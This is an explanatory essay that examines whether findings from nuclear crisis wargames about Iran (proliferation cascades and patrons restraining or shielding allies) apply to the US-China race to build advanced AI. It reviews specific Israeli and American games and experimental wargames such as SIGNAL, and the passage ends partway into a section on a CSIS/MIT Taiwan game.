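# Do findings from nuclear crisis simulations and wargames apply to the race to build advanced AI?

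## The two nuclear findings and what it would take for them to apply to AI

In a nuclear crisis simulation, or wargame, players take the parts of governments or other actors and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. American officials were playing such games by the late 1950s, and think tanks and universities now run them too. Two findings recur in games about a state that acquires the bomb. Its neighbours respond with their own weapons programmes or with attacks, and powerful states quietly hold their allies back or shield them.

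The United States and China are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence, and officials in Washington often describe that competition in nuclear terms. If the comparison is sound, the games may give some warning of how the AI race will go, but otherwise they may mislead the people who rely on them.

### How a crisis simulation works

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, lists four ingredients of a wargame: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. She concedes that historical practice is much looser, and that board games, video games and discussions among officials have all been called wargames. In political-military wargames, organisers divide the players into teams, usually one per government, and give them a situation. Each team chooses a move, and a control group of regional and military experts decides the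 results, from the effect of a bombing campaign to the mood of the American public. The teams then face a new situation. Some games get through three moves in a day, while others last two weeks.

The players are sometimes people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. The director of the CIA and the president's national security adviser both played in the Sigma games of 1964, which dealt with Vietnam. More often, the players are retired officials and academics. *Osiraq Redux* (Pollack, 2010) describes an exercise in which the American team had about ten members, all of whom had held senior government or military posts. The choice of players can change the result. When Schneider's group ran one game with both NATO players and South American officers, the South Americans were more willing than the NATO players to attack the other side's nuclear forces early.

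Strategists use games because they have little else to study. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a war with nuclear weapons, and President Truman is the only leader who has ordered their use in war, as a reviewer for ISSF, a scholarly forum on security studies, points out. Even counting broadly, Bennett's *Historical Case Study* finds only twelve cases in which leaders used the weapons, seriously contemplated it or might have considered it, and thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button* (Pauly 2018) adds evidence from the files of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972. It found that officials held back from nuclear use partly for fear of retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

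Games have also influenced policy. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) credits Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, with helping to turn the US government away from the idea that it could control nuclear escalation.

The players make their own choices, but the control group invents the consequences, and other players might have chosen differently. A single seminar game is therefore useful for exploring a problem but cannot support general conclusions, according to an article in Lawfare. Schneider recommends running the same game many times with different people. Rautenbach favours experimental wargames, in which researchers simplify the game to vary one thing, such as whether players have an AI adviser, and compare the results. The games about an Iranian bomb that illustrate the two findings below were older-style seminar games, each run once.

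### The cascade

A threshold crossing is a step that others treat as a change in kind, such as a first nuclear test or a first nuclear use. In AI, the counterpart would be developing a system that people believe has reached some critical capability. A cascade is a chain of responses in which one actor's threshold crossing leads others to cross, arm, attack or speed up.

Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, a think tank at Tel Aviv University, ran a game that opened with an Iranian nuclear test. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Could Israel live with a nuclear Iran*, Saudi Arabia moved to acquire its own bomb, while Israel considered a formal defence pact with the United States and kept open the option of a strike. Such a strike would have been a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. The usual example is Israel's bombing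 of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. War did not break out immediately in the game, and the Iranian team used its bomb to bargain over sanctions. A cascade need not be fast or violent, as long as crossing the threshold leads others to do what they would not otherwise have done.

AI developers that are already working as fast as they can will keep releasing stronger systems whatever their rivals do, so a release that follows a rival's breakthrough is evidence of a cascade only if the breakthrough changed someone's plans.

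### Deterrence, compellence and second strike

The finding about patrons uses terms that strategists developed in the first decades of the Cold War. Deterrence means keeping an actor from taking a step by making it expect that the step will fail or do it more harm than good. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives the example of a driver who deters another from driving through by parking across the road. The parked driver only has to stay there, and the other driver must decide whether to collide.

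Schelling's term "compellence" means using threats to make an actor do or undo something. Suppose a driver wants a parked car to move out of his way. He has to build up so much speed that he cannot stop, leaving the parked driver as the only person who can prevent the crash. Compellence is harder than deterrence because the one making the threat must act first, set a deadline, and persuade the other side that no further demands will follow if it complies. The distinction applies fairly easily to AI. Using threats to keep a rival from starting to train a powerful system is deterrence, while using them to make it halt the training or delete a finished system is compellence.

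Mutual nuclear deterrence depends on second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He put the chance that even one of those bombers would survive a surprise attack, though dispersed and in strong shelters, at about one in a million. A defender with surviving bombers would still have to make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy a target that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. The defender also had to keep the force running safely and affordably in peacetime. Deterrence therefore depends on what a state could still do after the worst attack, which may be far less than the size of its arsenal suggests.

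The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal borrows directly from this body of thought. Under MAIM, states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it.

### What patrons do

A patron is a powerful state on which an ally depends for protection, arms, technology or money. Tacit deterrence by patrons covers two different things, which accounts of the games tend not to distinguish. The first is restraint of an ally, in which a patron keeps its own ally from acting by threatening, openly or tacitly, to withhold support. The second is cover for an ally, which is the protection an ally has because its enemies fear the patron's response. Strategists call this extended deterrence.

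Both mechanisms were present in a game at Herzliya, near Tel Aviv, in May 2010, which assumed that Iran already had the bomb. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran backs, fired missiles at Israel's Defence Ministry, and Israel did not strike back. According to Gulf News' *Israel war game assumes Iran has bomb*, the retired general who played Israel's defence minister credited Iran's deterrence. This is an example of cover, with Iran as the patron and Hezbollah as the ally. But the American team publicly supported Israel's right to self-defence while privately insisting that it stand down, which is an example of restraint. Hartman reports in *Simulation* that the game's conclusions attributed Israel's inaction mainly to Iran's weapon, although the player leading the Israeli team had said he would wait to coordinate with Washington. Either mechanism could explain why Israel did not strike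 back, and a single run of the game cannot separate their effects.

Patrons have restrained their allies before. In June 1945 French troops under de Gaulle occupied a piece of northern Italy that France hoped to annex, and warned their allies against trying to dislodge them. Instead of trying, Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended entirely on those supplies, so it withdrew. Schelling admired the method for being too mild to provoke a fight. In his terms it was compellence, because the French had already moved, and making an ally withdraw is harder than deterring it from moving in the first place.

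### Who is racing to build advanced AI

An AI developer is a company or state laboratory that trains the most capable AI systems. The leading American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, they are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, and the United States has about seven times China's computing power, largely because Washington restricts the export of advanced chips. China has the advantage in electricity, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. The race looks closer in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược* from Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV. The index had the best American model only about 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

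The declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is the level beyond that, AI that far exceeds people. Neither has an agreed test, and politics has made the terms less clear. VOV reports that an executive order of September 2026 told American agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the APEC summit that November that his country led the world in superintelligence. He was not announcing that anyone had reached either level.

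Officials compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because it combined a vast national effort with the fear that an enemy would finish first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany might be working on such a bomb. An essay in War on the Rocks traces the comparison through recent policy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* quotes Trump's version, "Whoever wins AI wins", and likens the resulting race to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory in which two parties would both gain by cooperating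 but neither can trust the other to do so. Each side would be safer if both slowed down, but each keeps going because the other might cheat.

Some writers doubt that there is one race with one finishing line. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, question how real the race is. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers, who are short of chips and guided by Beijing, are pursuing different kinds of progress from American developers. If so, an American breakthrough might alarm Beijing less than a rival's nuclear test would.

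### Conditions for carrying the findings over

The test below turns the steps that each nuclear finding depends on into questions about AI. It is not a standard test in the field. A finding applies to AI only if all of its own conditions hold.

| Finding | Condition | The question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Rivals see the crossing | Can outsiders tell that a developer has reached a new level of capability? |
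| Cascade | Rivals feel threatened by it | Do they take it for a danger to the state, or for a good product? |
| Cascade | Rivals can respond in time | Do they have the chips, power and skill, or the means of attack, before the leader is out of reach? |
| Cascade | Rivals lack a protector or pact that makes a response unnecessary | Would an ally's AI, or a treaty, serve instead of a programme of their own? |
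| Restraint of an ally | The ally depends on the patron | Does it need the patron's chips, models, money or protection? |
| Restraint of an ally | The patron sees what the ally does | Can the patron observe what the ally trains and uses? |
| Restraint of an ally | The ally believes the threat to withhold support | Would the patron really cut off a partner and customer? |
| Cover for an ally | The enemy believes that the patron would act | Would a saboteur of the ally's data centres expect the patron to retaliate? |

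The conditions about threat and ability come from a dispute over whether an Iranian bomb would set off an arms race. Some analysts held that it would not, because Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Egypt lacked the motive, money and technology to follow. Yadlin and Golov (2012), in *A Nuclear Iran*, examined the same three factors and reached the opposite conclusion.

History supports the condition about protectors. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that China's 1964 nuclear test tempted more states to seek the bomb than scholars commonly believe, and that only India built an arsenal in response largely because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop others from following. In a later paper, Miller (2024) lists American allies' doubts about Washington's commitment to protect them among the possible triggers of new nuclear programmes. In the AI race, the United States and China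 have no protector, so only a pact between them could make a response unnecessary, but other countries, such as Japan or Germany, might settle for access to American systems.

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy's study of West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969, is the clearest guide to restraint. A promise of American protection was not enough to end that pursuit. Washington also had to threaten abandonment and, as an ISSF discussion of the article explains, assure West Germany that protection would continue if it complied. In Gerzhoy's theory, whether such a threat succeeds depends on how much the ally relies on the patron for its defence. According to The Jewish Press, the American team in the Tel Aviv institute's game similarly offered Israel a defence treaty and told it not to attack Iran. Most leading AI developers are companies, not allied states, but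 a government can be much like a patron to a company if the company needs its contracts, export licences or protection from theft.

The table lists only one condition for cover, but it is hard to meet. McCallion, writing for the think tank Defense Priorities, notes that deterrence requires an adversary to perceive both the capability and the will to carry out a threat. Will is harder to demonstrate when the threat is made on someone else's behalf. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. A patron can address such doubts by making it hard for itself to stay out of a conflict, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would inevitably involve them. But the firmer the patron's commitment, the less its ally has to fear from a threat to withdraw it, so strengthening cover for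 an ally may weaken the patron's power to restrain that ally.

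## What players did in role-played nuclear crises

Both findings draw heavily on a few games about Iran that Israeli and American institutes ran between 2009 and 2021. Organisers or reporters published enough about five of them to reconstruct what the players did.

| Organiser | Date | Players | Where play began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saban Center, Brookings Institution | 14 December 2009 | Americans, in three teams | Israel has just bombed Iran's nuclear sites |
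| IDC Herzliya, a college near Tel Aviv | 16 May 2010 | Mostly Israeli experts and former officials, in 20 teams | Iran has declared itself a nuclear power |
| Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Tel Aviv | Probably autumn 2011 | Israeli former officials and intelligence experts | Iran tests a nuclear weapon |
| INSS | 24 September 2012 | Israeli former diplomats and officers, in ten teams | Israel has just bombed Iran's nuclear sites |
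| Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American non-profit | August 2021 | 17 participants, mostly from American institutions | Iran threatens to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

### Two patrons at Herzliya

The Herzliya game is the most useful of the five for studying patrons because both sides had one. The United States backed Israel, and a nuclear-armed Iran backed Hezbollah. The organisers modelled it on a game at Harvard the previous December. That game ended with Russia and China on Iran's side and a crisis between the United States and Israel, according to Missri (2010) in *IDC Simulation*. Hartman reports that the organisers hoped for a more promising result this time.

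Each team had a classroom marked with its flag, and players did some of their bargaining in the corridors, according to a reporter's account carried by JMCC. Dan Kurtzer, a former American ambassador to Israel and Egypt, played President Obama. Zalman Shoval, a former Israeli ambassador to the United States, played Prime Minister Netanyahu, and Eitan Ben Eliahu, a retired general, played his defence minister, according to Israel National News. Aharon Ze'evi-Farkash, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, led the Iranian team.

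In the script, Iran declared itself a nuclear power in 2011. Soon afterwards, Hezbollah's missiles hit the Defence Ministry in Tel Aviv and caused heavy casualties. Shoval called this a very serious act of war and said he would ask the opposition to join an emergency government. His team wanted to hit back on a scale that would have led to all-out war. According to Gulf News, Arab rivals of Iran discreetly encouraged the Israelis to "go all the way".

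Kurtzer promised Israel "essentially an open checkbook" for military aid, and American personnel on the ground. But he refused to treat the attack as the start of an all-out war, and said he hoped Israel would avoid a disproportionate response. In private, his team insisted that Israel stand down to give crisis talks a chance, and Israel did. Neither Hartman nor Gulf News mentions a threat to cut off aid, though Israel had a lot to lose by ignoring a country that had just promised it so much.

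The organisers then escalated the crisis with intelligence that Iran had passed radioactive material to Hezbollah for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter such material. The UN Security Council gave Lebanon 48 hours to disarm Hezbollah and return the material, and Lebanon replied that it would need international help. The United States assembled a coalition to enter Lebanon and dismantle Hezbollah by force, while Israel again stayed out. Kurtzer was pleased that Israel had been restrained and that the United States was leading a willing coalition. He thought China and Russia would go along because they did not want their own terrorists to get nuclear weapons.

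The organisers concluded that Iran's bomb would deter a massive Israeli response as long as the attacks on Israel were conventional. Iran's team had said it would protect its allies, including Hezbollah. The bomb seems to have protected Hezbollah from Israel acting alone after Hezbollah's conventional missile attack on Tel Aviv. The same bomb did not stop an American-led coalition from going into Lebanon once Hezbollah had radioactive material. The protection an ally got from its patron's weapon therefore depended on who was threatening the ally and what the ally had done.

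China, a possible patron of Iran, hardly took part in the game. Avrum Ehrlich, who led the Chinese team, complained that the organisers had not consulted his team at length, although China accounted for some 20 per cent of Iran's economy and, in his view, had far more influence over Iran than the United States did. The game therefore does not show whether China would have restrained Iran as the United States restrained Israel.

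### Restraint without an Iranian bomb

The Saban Center's game suggests that Israeli teams were no less cautious when Iran had no bomb, which is evidence against the idea that fear of the bomb stopped Israel at Herzliya. The participants were two dozen former senior American officials and Middle East specialists (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). Play began just after an Israeli strike on Iran, which Israel had carried out without warning Washington. To test what would follow if Israel got everything it hoped for, the control group assumed that Israel had secretly developed munitions that could destroy even Iran's underground facilities.

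The Israeli team brought the American team ideas for building on this success. In Pollack's paraphrase, the Americans replied that the Israelis had made a mess and should go sit in the corner while the United States cleaned it up. They insisted that Israel make no further attacks on Iran or, at first, on its Lebanese and Palestinian allies. They also pledged to defend Israel, sent Patriot air-defence batteries and Aegis warships, and linked the two countries' air-defence teams.

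The Israeli team accepted these terms while under fire, apart from two covert operations it had already set in motion. Hezbollah's attacks grew to about a hundred short-range rockets a day against northern Israel and around half a dozen longer-range ones against Haifa and Tel Aviv. The rockets killed very few people but crippled the economy, and one Israeli player complained that a third of the population was living in shelters. The Israelis asked Washington either to act or to let them fight. Eight days after the first strike, the Americans let them attack Hezbollah, though still not Iran, and the Israeli team ordered a 48-hour air and special-forces assault on Lebanon.

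Israel changed its conduct in the game when the United States changed what it would permit, and Iran never had a bomb. Of the five games, this one offers the clearest evidence of a patron restraining its ally.

It also suggests that an ally can get around its patron by acting without asking. The American players were angry that Israel had given no warning and complained to the control group that this was unrealistic, but most later changed their minds. If Israel had told them, even at the last minute, they would have demanded that it call off the strike and been much angrier if it had then attacked anyway. Israel's silence also allowed Washington to say truthfully that it had not condoned the attack. Some players on both teams thought Israel's strategy had been to start a war that the United States would have to finish, though some members of the Israeli team disagreed vehemently.

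INSS used a very similar scenario in a game that DeSanto's *Israeli War Games Overlook Flagrant International Law Violations* dates to 24 September 2012. Israeli aircraft struck in three waves after midnight on 9 November, and Washington learned of the attack when the aircraft were already on their way. INSS's own report, *War Game*, gives an initial estimate that the strike had set Iran's programme back by nearly three years. Iran fired about 100 missiles at Tel Aviv, the nuclear research centre at Dimona and other cities, and another 100 in the next round. Israel bombed one major target again to finish destroying it, but otherwise held back.

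This time the American team kept its disagreements with Israel to itself and stood by its ally. INSS attributes Israel's restraint mainly to the Israeli players' own judgement. They believed the public could endure the missiles because it saw the war as unavoidable and because the strike had achieved its goals. An ally may therefore hold back because it already has what it wanted. That cannot explain Herzliya, where Israel had been attacked and had gained nothing. But it does make an Israeli team's failure to retaliate weak evidence for either kind of patron deterrence, unless something else shows why the team held back.

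The organisers of NPEC's game wrote the events below in advance, including Washington's attempt to stop an Israeli strike, so none of them is evidence of what players would do. In the scenario, set out in *Iran Leaving the NPT* (Sokolski, 2021), Israel obtains photographs of Iran manufacturing implosion devices, the explosive assemblies that compress a bomb's nuclear core. Israel asks the United States to refuel its strike aircraft in the air, the Secretary of State refuses, and Israel leaks the photographs to The New York Times.

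The players warned Israel that if it struck Iran, it would be acting alone and could not assume American support. They also promised to defend Israel if it was attacked. The player acting as energy secretary then gave the Israelis an American estimate that Iran would not have five weapons until near the end of 2022, which left time for diplomacy. Israel had argued that Iran would need five weapons to pose a military threat. This combination of threat and reassurance resembles the one Gerzhoy found in American dealings with West Germany, with shared intelligence added. It may not have been enough, because the team's plan for going back to the UN still depended on Washington being able to persuade Israel not to strike.

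The teams playing the United States may have just been repeating American policy at the time. Pollack notes that two successive administrations had made clear that they did not want Israel to strike Iran. That policy later changed. Israel and Iran fought a 12-day missile war in June 2025, which JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) mentions, and in 2026 the United States fought Iran alongside Israel. Former officials know a great deal about how their government restrains an ally, but they are much less able to predict whether it will still want to in ten years.

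### How the enemy reads restraint

When a country restrains an ally, it can weaken the protection it gives that ally. In the Saban game, the American team contacted the Iranians through several channels at once. It said it had not known about the strike, had ordered Israel to stop, and wanted to meet to arrange an end to the fighting. The Americans meant to calm the crisis, and several hoped to transform relations with Tehran. The Iranian team took the messages, and Israel's obedience, as signs of weakness or a wish to avoid a conflict. All its members said American conduct had emboldened them.

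The Iranians went on to test how far American protection extended. They believed they could attack Saudi Arabia, including its oil industry, without necessarily provoking an American military response, so they fired missiles at the oil-processing centre at Abqaiq. When the Americans responded mildly, the Iranians fired at Dhahran and began mining the Strait of Hormuz. The mines severely damaged a tanker and an American minesweeper. In response, the American team gave up on talks, began a massive reinforcement of the Gulf and publicly committed itself to clearing the strait, by force if necessary. Pollack thought another move or two would probably have ended with the destruction of Iran's forces in and around the strait.

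Throughout, the same aggressive Iranian team chose not to attack American forces in Iraq or Afghanistan. The team believed the United States would defend itself but doubted it would fight for Saudi Arabia. Schelling had heard Frenchmen express the same doubt about France. The control group and several of the Iranian players thought the real government in Tehran would have been more cautious about attacking Saudi oil.

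The Iranian players gave another reason for their boldness. Israel had destroyed the only thing they valued that it could destroy, so they felt they had nothing left to lose. They said they would have been more careful if part of the nuclear programme had survived for Israel to threaten again. This matters for any plan to deter a country by threatening to sabotage its AI project, because the threat loses its force once the saboteur has fully carried it out.

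In INSS's 2012 game, by contrast, the American team presented a united front with Israel and decided to use force only if Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz or attacked American allies and assets in the Gulf. Iran at first avoided American targets, but as the game went on and the Iranians felt cornered, they too came to see closing the strait and attacking America's Gulf allies as their strongest option. The crisis did not spread to the Gulf in the 48 hours that the game covered, and INSS lists clear American support for Israel among the things likely to contain such a crisis. The two games are only weak evidence for open support over even-handedness, because the Saban game lasted eight days of game time and had different players.

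A gentler American approach also failed to impress the Iranian players in a November 2009 INSS game about nuclear talks between Washington and Tehran. According to the Washington Institute's comparison of that winter's games, they considered the United States weak and indecisive, and Iran was continuing its nuclear programme when the game ended.

### Allies that a patron cannot command

Iran was a patron too, and in the 2012 game it wanted its allies to fight. It had supplied Hezbollah with 50,000 missiles and rockets for this kind of war and pressed it hard to launch them in large numbers. The Hezbollah team feared bringing heavy damage on Lebanon again, so it fired only at military targets, mainly airfields and missile defences. Israel's restraint helped it justify going no further. Hamas did just enough to show Iran some commitment without giving Israel an excuse for a large attack on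 Gaza. It could not control the smaller armed groups there and asked the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt to help restrain them.

Patrikarakos (2012), who watched the game, instead wrote in *How Israel simulated war with Iran* that both organisations stayed out of the conflict altogether. The organisers' account is more detailed and probably more reliable, but in both accounts Iran's allies did much less than Iran asked.

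In the Saban game, Hezbollah fired heavily while Hamas showed more restraint. Pollack explains that Hamas held back because it was less close to Iran and did not want to look like an Iranian proxy in its upcoming elections. Supplying an ally with weapons did not give Iran control over how the ally used them. Truman had an easier time with the French army in 1945 because he wanted it to withdraw and it needed new American supplies every day it stayed. Hezbollah already had its rockets, and Iran wanted it to risk being destroyed.

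### What followed an Iranian test

INSS's game about a nuclear test is the main source for the finding about cascades. Press accounts disagree about when it took place. *Israeli think-tank looking at scenarios if Iran gets the bomb* (2012) reproduces a Times of London report that placed the game in the first week of January 2012. The Christian Science Monitor put it about three months before tension with Iran rose that January. The earlier date is more likely, because Powerbase's *Yoel Guzansky*, a profile of one of the two INSS fellows who wrote up the game, dates their report to October 2011.

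A former national security adviser and a former deputy foreign minister played Israel, and experts from the university and the intelligence community played Iran. The scenario set the test in January 2013, after a series of provocations in which Iran called for a new border with Iraq, claimed sovereignty over Bahrain and took low-level action against ships of the US Fifth Fleet. Responses to the test varied widely.

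| Actor | Response to the Iranian test |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Starts its own nuclear weapons programme, dissatisfied with American guarantees |
| Egypt | Pushes for military action against Iran |
| Turkey | Avoids a showdown with Iran, and would leave NATO if Israel joined |
| United States | Urges Israel not to retaliate and offers it a defence pact, possibly with NATO membership |
| Russia | Proposes a pact with the United States to stop nuclear weapons spreading in the region |
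| Israel | Plays down the threat and considers the pact, but keeps the option of a strike |
| Iran | Offers not to use the weapon if other states lift economic sanctions |

Only Saudi Arabia responded to Iran's test by seeking a bomb. This counts against the hope that a protector makes a response unnecessary, since Saudi Arabia already had American guarantees and did not think them good enough. Egypt and Turkey, which analysts often list with Saudi Arabia as likely to follow Iran, reacted in opposite ways, but neither started a programme. Russia turned to its rival, the United States, for help in keeping other states from following Iran, while Washington tried to both restrain and reassure Israel.

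War did not follow immediately either. Guzansky told The Christian Science Monitor that this might surprise people, and added, "The sky won't fall." The possibility of an Israeli attack still influenced the bargaining. Passages from the organisers' report in Ynetnews' *Israel preparing for nuclear Iran* describe the threat of a strike as still relevant after the test, and The Times's longer extract says it was useful mainly as leverage, perhaps less on Iran than on other governments. An ally that its patron is holding back can thus use the possibility of acting alone to get something from the patron. Israel may have been offered the treaty in return for holding off.

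It is hard to tell how much of the cascade the players chose. The Christian Science Monitor describes the Saudi move as an event in the game. The Times wrote that the specialists "assumed" the responses would occur, and that all the predictions rested on countries' current policies. If the Saudi programme was an assumption, it is an expert forecast, and no player weighed the cost and the risk of an attack before choosing it. Even if a player did choose it, deciding to build a bomb in a seminar room is much easier than running a programme for years while other countries try to stop it.

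The result also matched what senior Israelis already believed. The same week that INSS's results appeared, Major General Amir Eshel, the head of Israel's military planning division, warned that an Iranian bomb could set off a global arms race and deter Israel from striking Hamas and Hezbollah. INSS's players came from the same circle of officials and analysts, so their moves may reflect an opinion they shared before play began. Eshel's warning and the game's result should therefore not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

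Guzansky continued to examine the question outside the game in *Toward a Nuclear Middle East?*, written with Lindenstrauss. They consider each country's motives and capabilities to test whether Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Egypt would follow Iran. They also distinguish between building a nuclear infrastructure over the long term and obtaining a deterrent "off the shelf" in the short term. The consequences of the Saudi response in the game would depend heavily on which of these it meant, since a country that could buy a weapon might have one before the crisis ended.

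NPEC's participants also expected a cascade if Iran acquired nuclear weapons and remained in the NPT, or escaped punishment for violating it. They argued that other countries would then try to match Iran. Most participants therefore wanted severe sanctions on any violator until it gave up its weapons. They also thought that fear of losing military, commercial and political ties with the United States was probably still enough to keep South Korea from building a bomb. Participants expressed these opinions in discussion after the main moves, so the opinions carry less weight than a decision by a team with something to lose in the game.

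None of the five games covered a long enough period for a second or third country to finish a weapon. A much earlier study, Brody's *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (1963), used simulation to examine a "multi-nuclear future", in which the technology had already spread.

### How far to trust the results

The two games that began with an Israeli strike show how much the outcome can depend on the players. In both, the strike surprised Washington and went well, and Iran responded with missiles. The Saban game ended with the United States preparing to fight in the Gulf, whereas in INSS's game most countries avoided getting involved and the fighting stayed limited. Pollack believed that a somewhat less aggressive Iranian team would probably have avoided direct American military action. INSS acknowledged that some analysts expected an Israeli attack to lead to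 a world war while others expected the conflict to be contained, and it presented its game as one possible scenario, not a prediction.

INSS also admitted that its players had behaved very rationally and ignored domestic and external constraints. Real leaders worry about elections, rivals in their own governments and angry crowds, any of which might make them retaliate when a retired general playing a role would not. Patrikarakos thought it unlikely that Israel would escape so lightly in reality.

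A more serious problem is that people from one country or circle usually played every side. All the players in INSS's 2012 game were Israeli. In another simulation at IDC Herzliya, academics and analysts from Israeli institutions played the Syrian government and Hezbollah. The Saban game used only Americans. According to Pollack, its observers, including a very senior Israeli with experience of cabinet-level discussions, thought the American and Israeli teams had been true to life. But Pollack acknowledged that the Americans playing Iran could not know how its leaders would act, and that nobody present could judge whether they had got it right.

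The games are better evidence that Washington could restrain Israel than that Iran could protect Hezbollah or that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb. The players knew the American and Israeli governments well, and several had taken part in dealings between them. Iran's ability to protect Hezbollah depends on what an enemy believes, and a cascade depends on decisions in capitals such as Riyadh, whose officials took no part in INSS's games.

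Organisers also decided in advance that the threshold would be crossed, or was about to be. This practice began long before these five games. The US Department of Defense (1992) ran a crisis game in which Iran had secretly acquired nuclear weapons. To see what would happen if deterrence failed, the controllers began the second move with Iran detonating one at a port, killing several hundred Americans and many Saudis. This approach is sensible for studying responses, but it cannot show how likely the crossing is or whether threats might have prevented it. At Herzliya, JMCC's reporter heard two former Israeli generals dismiss the scenario as nonsense, and Kurtzer objected that starting on the day after Iran got the bomb assumed that American and Israeli policy had already failed.

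With a scripted test, players also don't have to argue about whether anyone has crossed the threshold. NPEC's players did argue about this, because the evidence in their game was a set of Israeli photographs that Iran called fakes. When the American ambassador took a resolution to the Security Council, most countries agreed that inspections were needed, but even allies such as France wanted more credible evidence of a violation first. American mistakes over Iraq and North Korea had damaged Washington's credibility. Russia and China demanded close scrutiny of the American intelligence, among other things, and then vetoed the resolution. There is no agreed test for AGI or superintelligence, so a claim that a rival's laboratory had reached either would probably start a similar dispute, and governments would have to choose their response before it was settled.

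## Controlled experiments with human players

The Herzliya organisers never ran a version of their game in which Iran had no bomb, so nobody can say whether Israel would have struck back in that case. Experimental wargames make such comparisons. Researchers run the same game many times, changing one thing between versions, and assign players to each version at random. Without random assignment, bolder players might end up mostly in one version and make a new weapon look more dangerous than it is. With enough players, random assignment tends to even out such differences.

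Researchers have to simplify a game to repeat it so often. Fixed rules or scripted events usually replace the control team that decides outcomes in a seminar game. Invented countries replace real ones, so players are less likely to act out what they expect of Iran or China. In return, researchers get better data, because an online game can record every move. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues write in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-offs that may not collect data rigorously.

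### Smaller nuclear weapons

SIGNAL is an online game that researchers in California built with Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used it to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which produce a limited effect such as a small blast. Critics fear that leaders would find these weapons easier to use. Supporters think they make deterrence more believable, because an enemy may doubt that anyone would answer a limited attack by destroying a city.

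Three people play as Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has none but gets slightly more resources. Over five rounds, the players score points for building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. Each round, they place tokens where they might act, which lets them bluff, and lay action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is nuclear, but not which weapon it is or where the player will use it. The players then decide, in random order, which cards to play. A high-yield weapon destroys six hexagons, and a low-yield weapon destroys one.

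In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons. In another 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher with the extra weapons, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The regression figures imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both versions.

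Reddie and Goldblum then put similar crises to 208 people in a survey. Respondents advised a leader about a rival's planned military base, a cyber attack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. This time the tailored weapons had a large effect. About a third of those with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with 60 to 64% of those who also had tailored ones. (The range reflects a discrepancy in the article, which gives the key coefficient as 1.316 in a table and 1.136 in the text.)

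In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie attributes such differences to survey respondents having "no skin in the game", whereas players are trying to win. The survey's design may also have contributed, because respondents could recommend as many options as they liked and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. Among respondents' top recommendations, nuclear use rose only from about 9% to 15%, which was not statistically significant. Having the weapons may have led people to include nuclear use among their recommendations without making it their first choice.

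The comparison is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask officials or the public how their country should respond to a rival's AI breakthrough. Respondents may endorse a drastic response that they would not choose if they had to give something up for it.

SIGNAL came close to testing the two nuclear findings but did not test either. Players asked for promises of no first use, sought protection under other players' nuclear umbrellas, and made and broke alliances. But Orange could never build a bomb, so the game could not produce a cascade of new nuclear states, and the researchers did not vary the alliances. In lecture slides from February, Reddie (2024) still listed nuclear proliferation and alliance dynamics as subjects for future research.

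### Whether the size of a lead matters

American officials want a large lead over China in AI, and nuclear strategists have long debated whether a larger arsenal deters better than a merely sufficient one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined that question in a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. They ran it 15 times with different American national security professionals, and members of the intelligence community played China.

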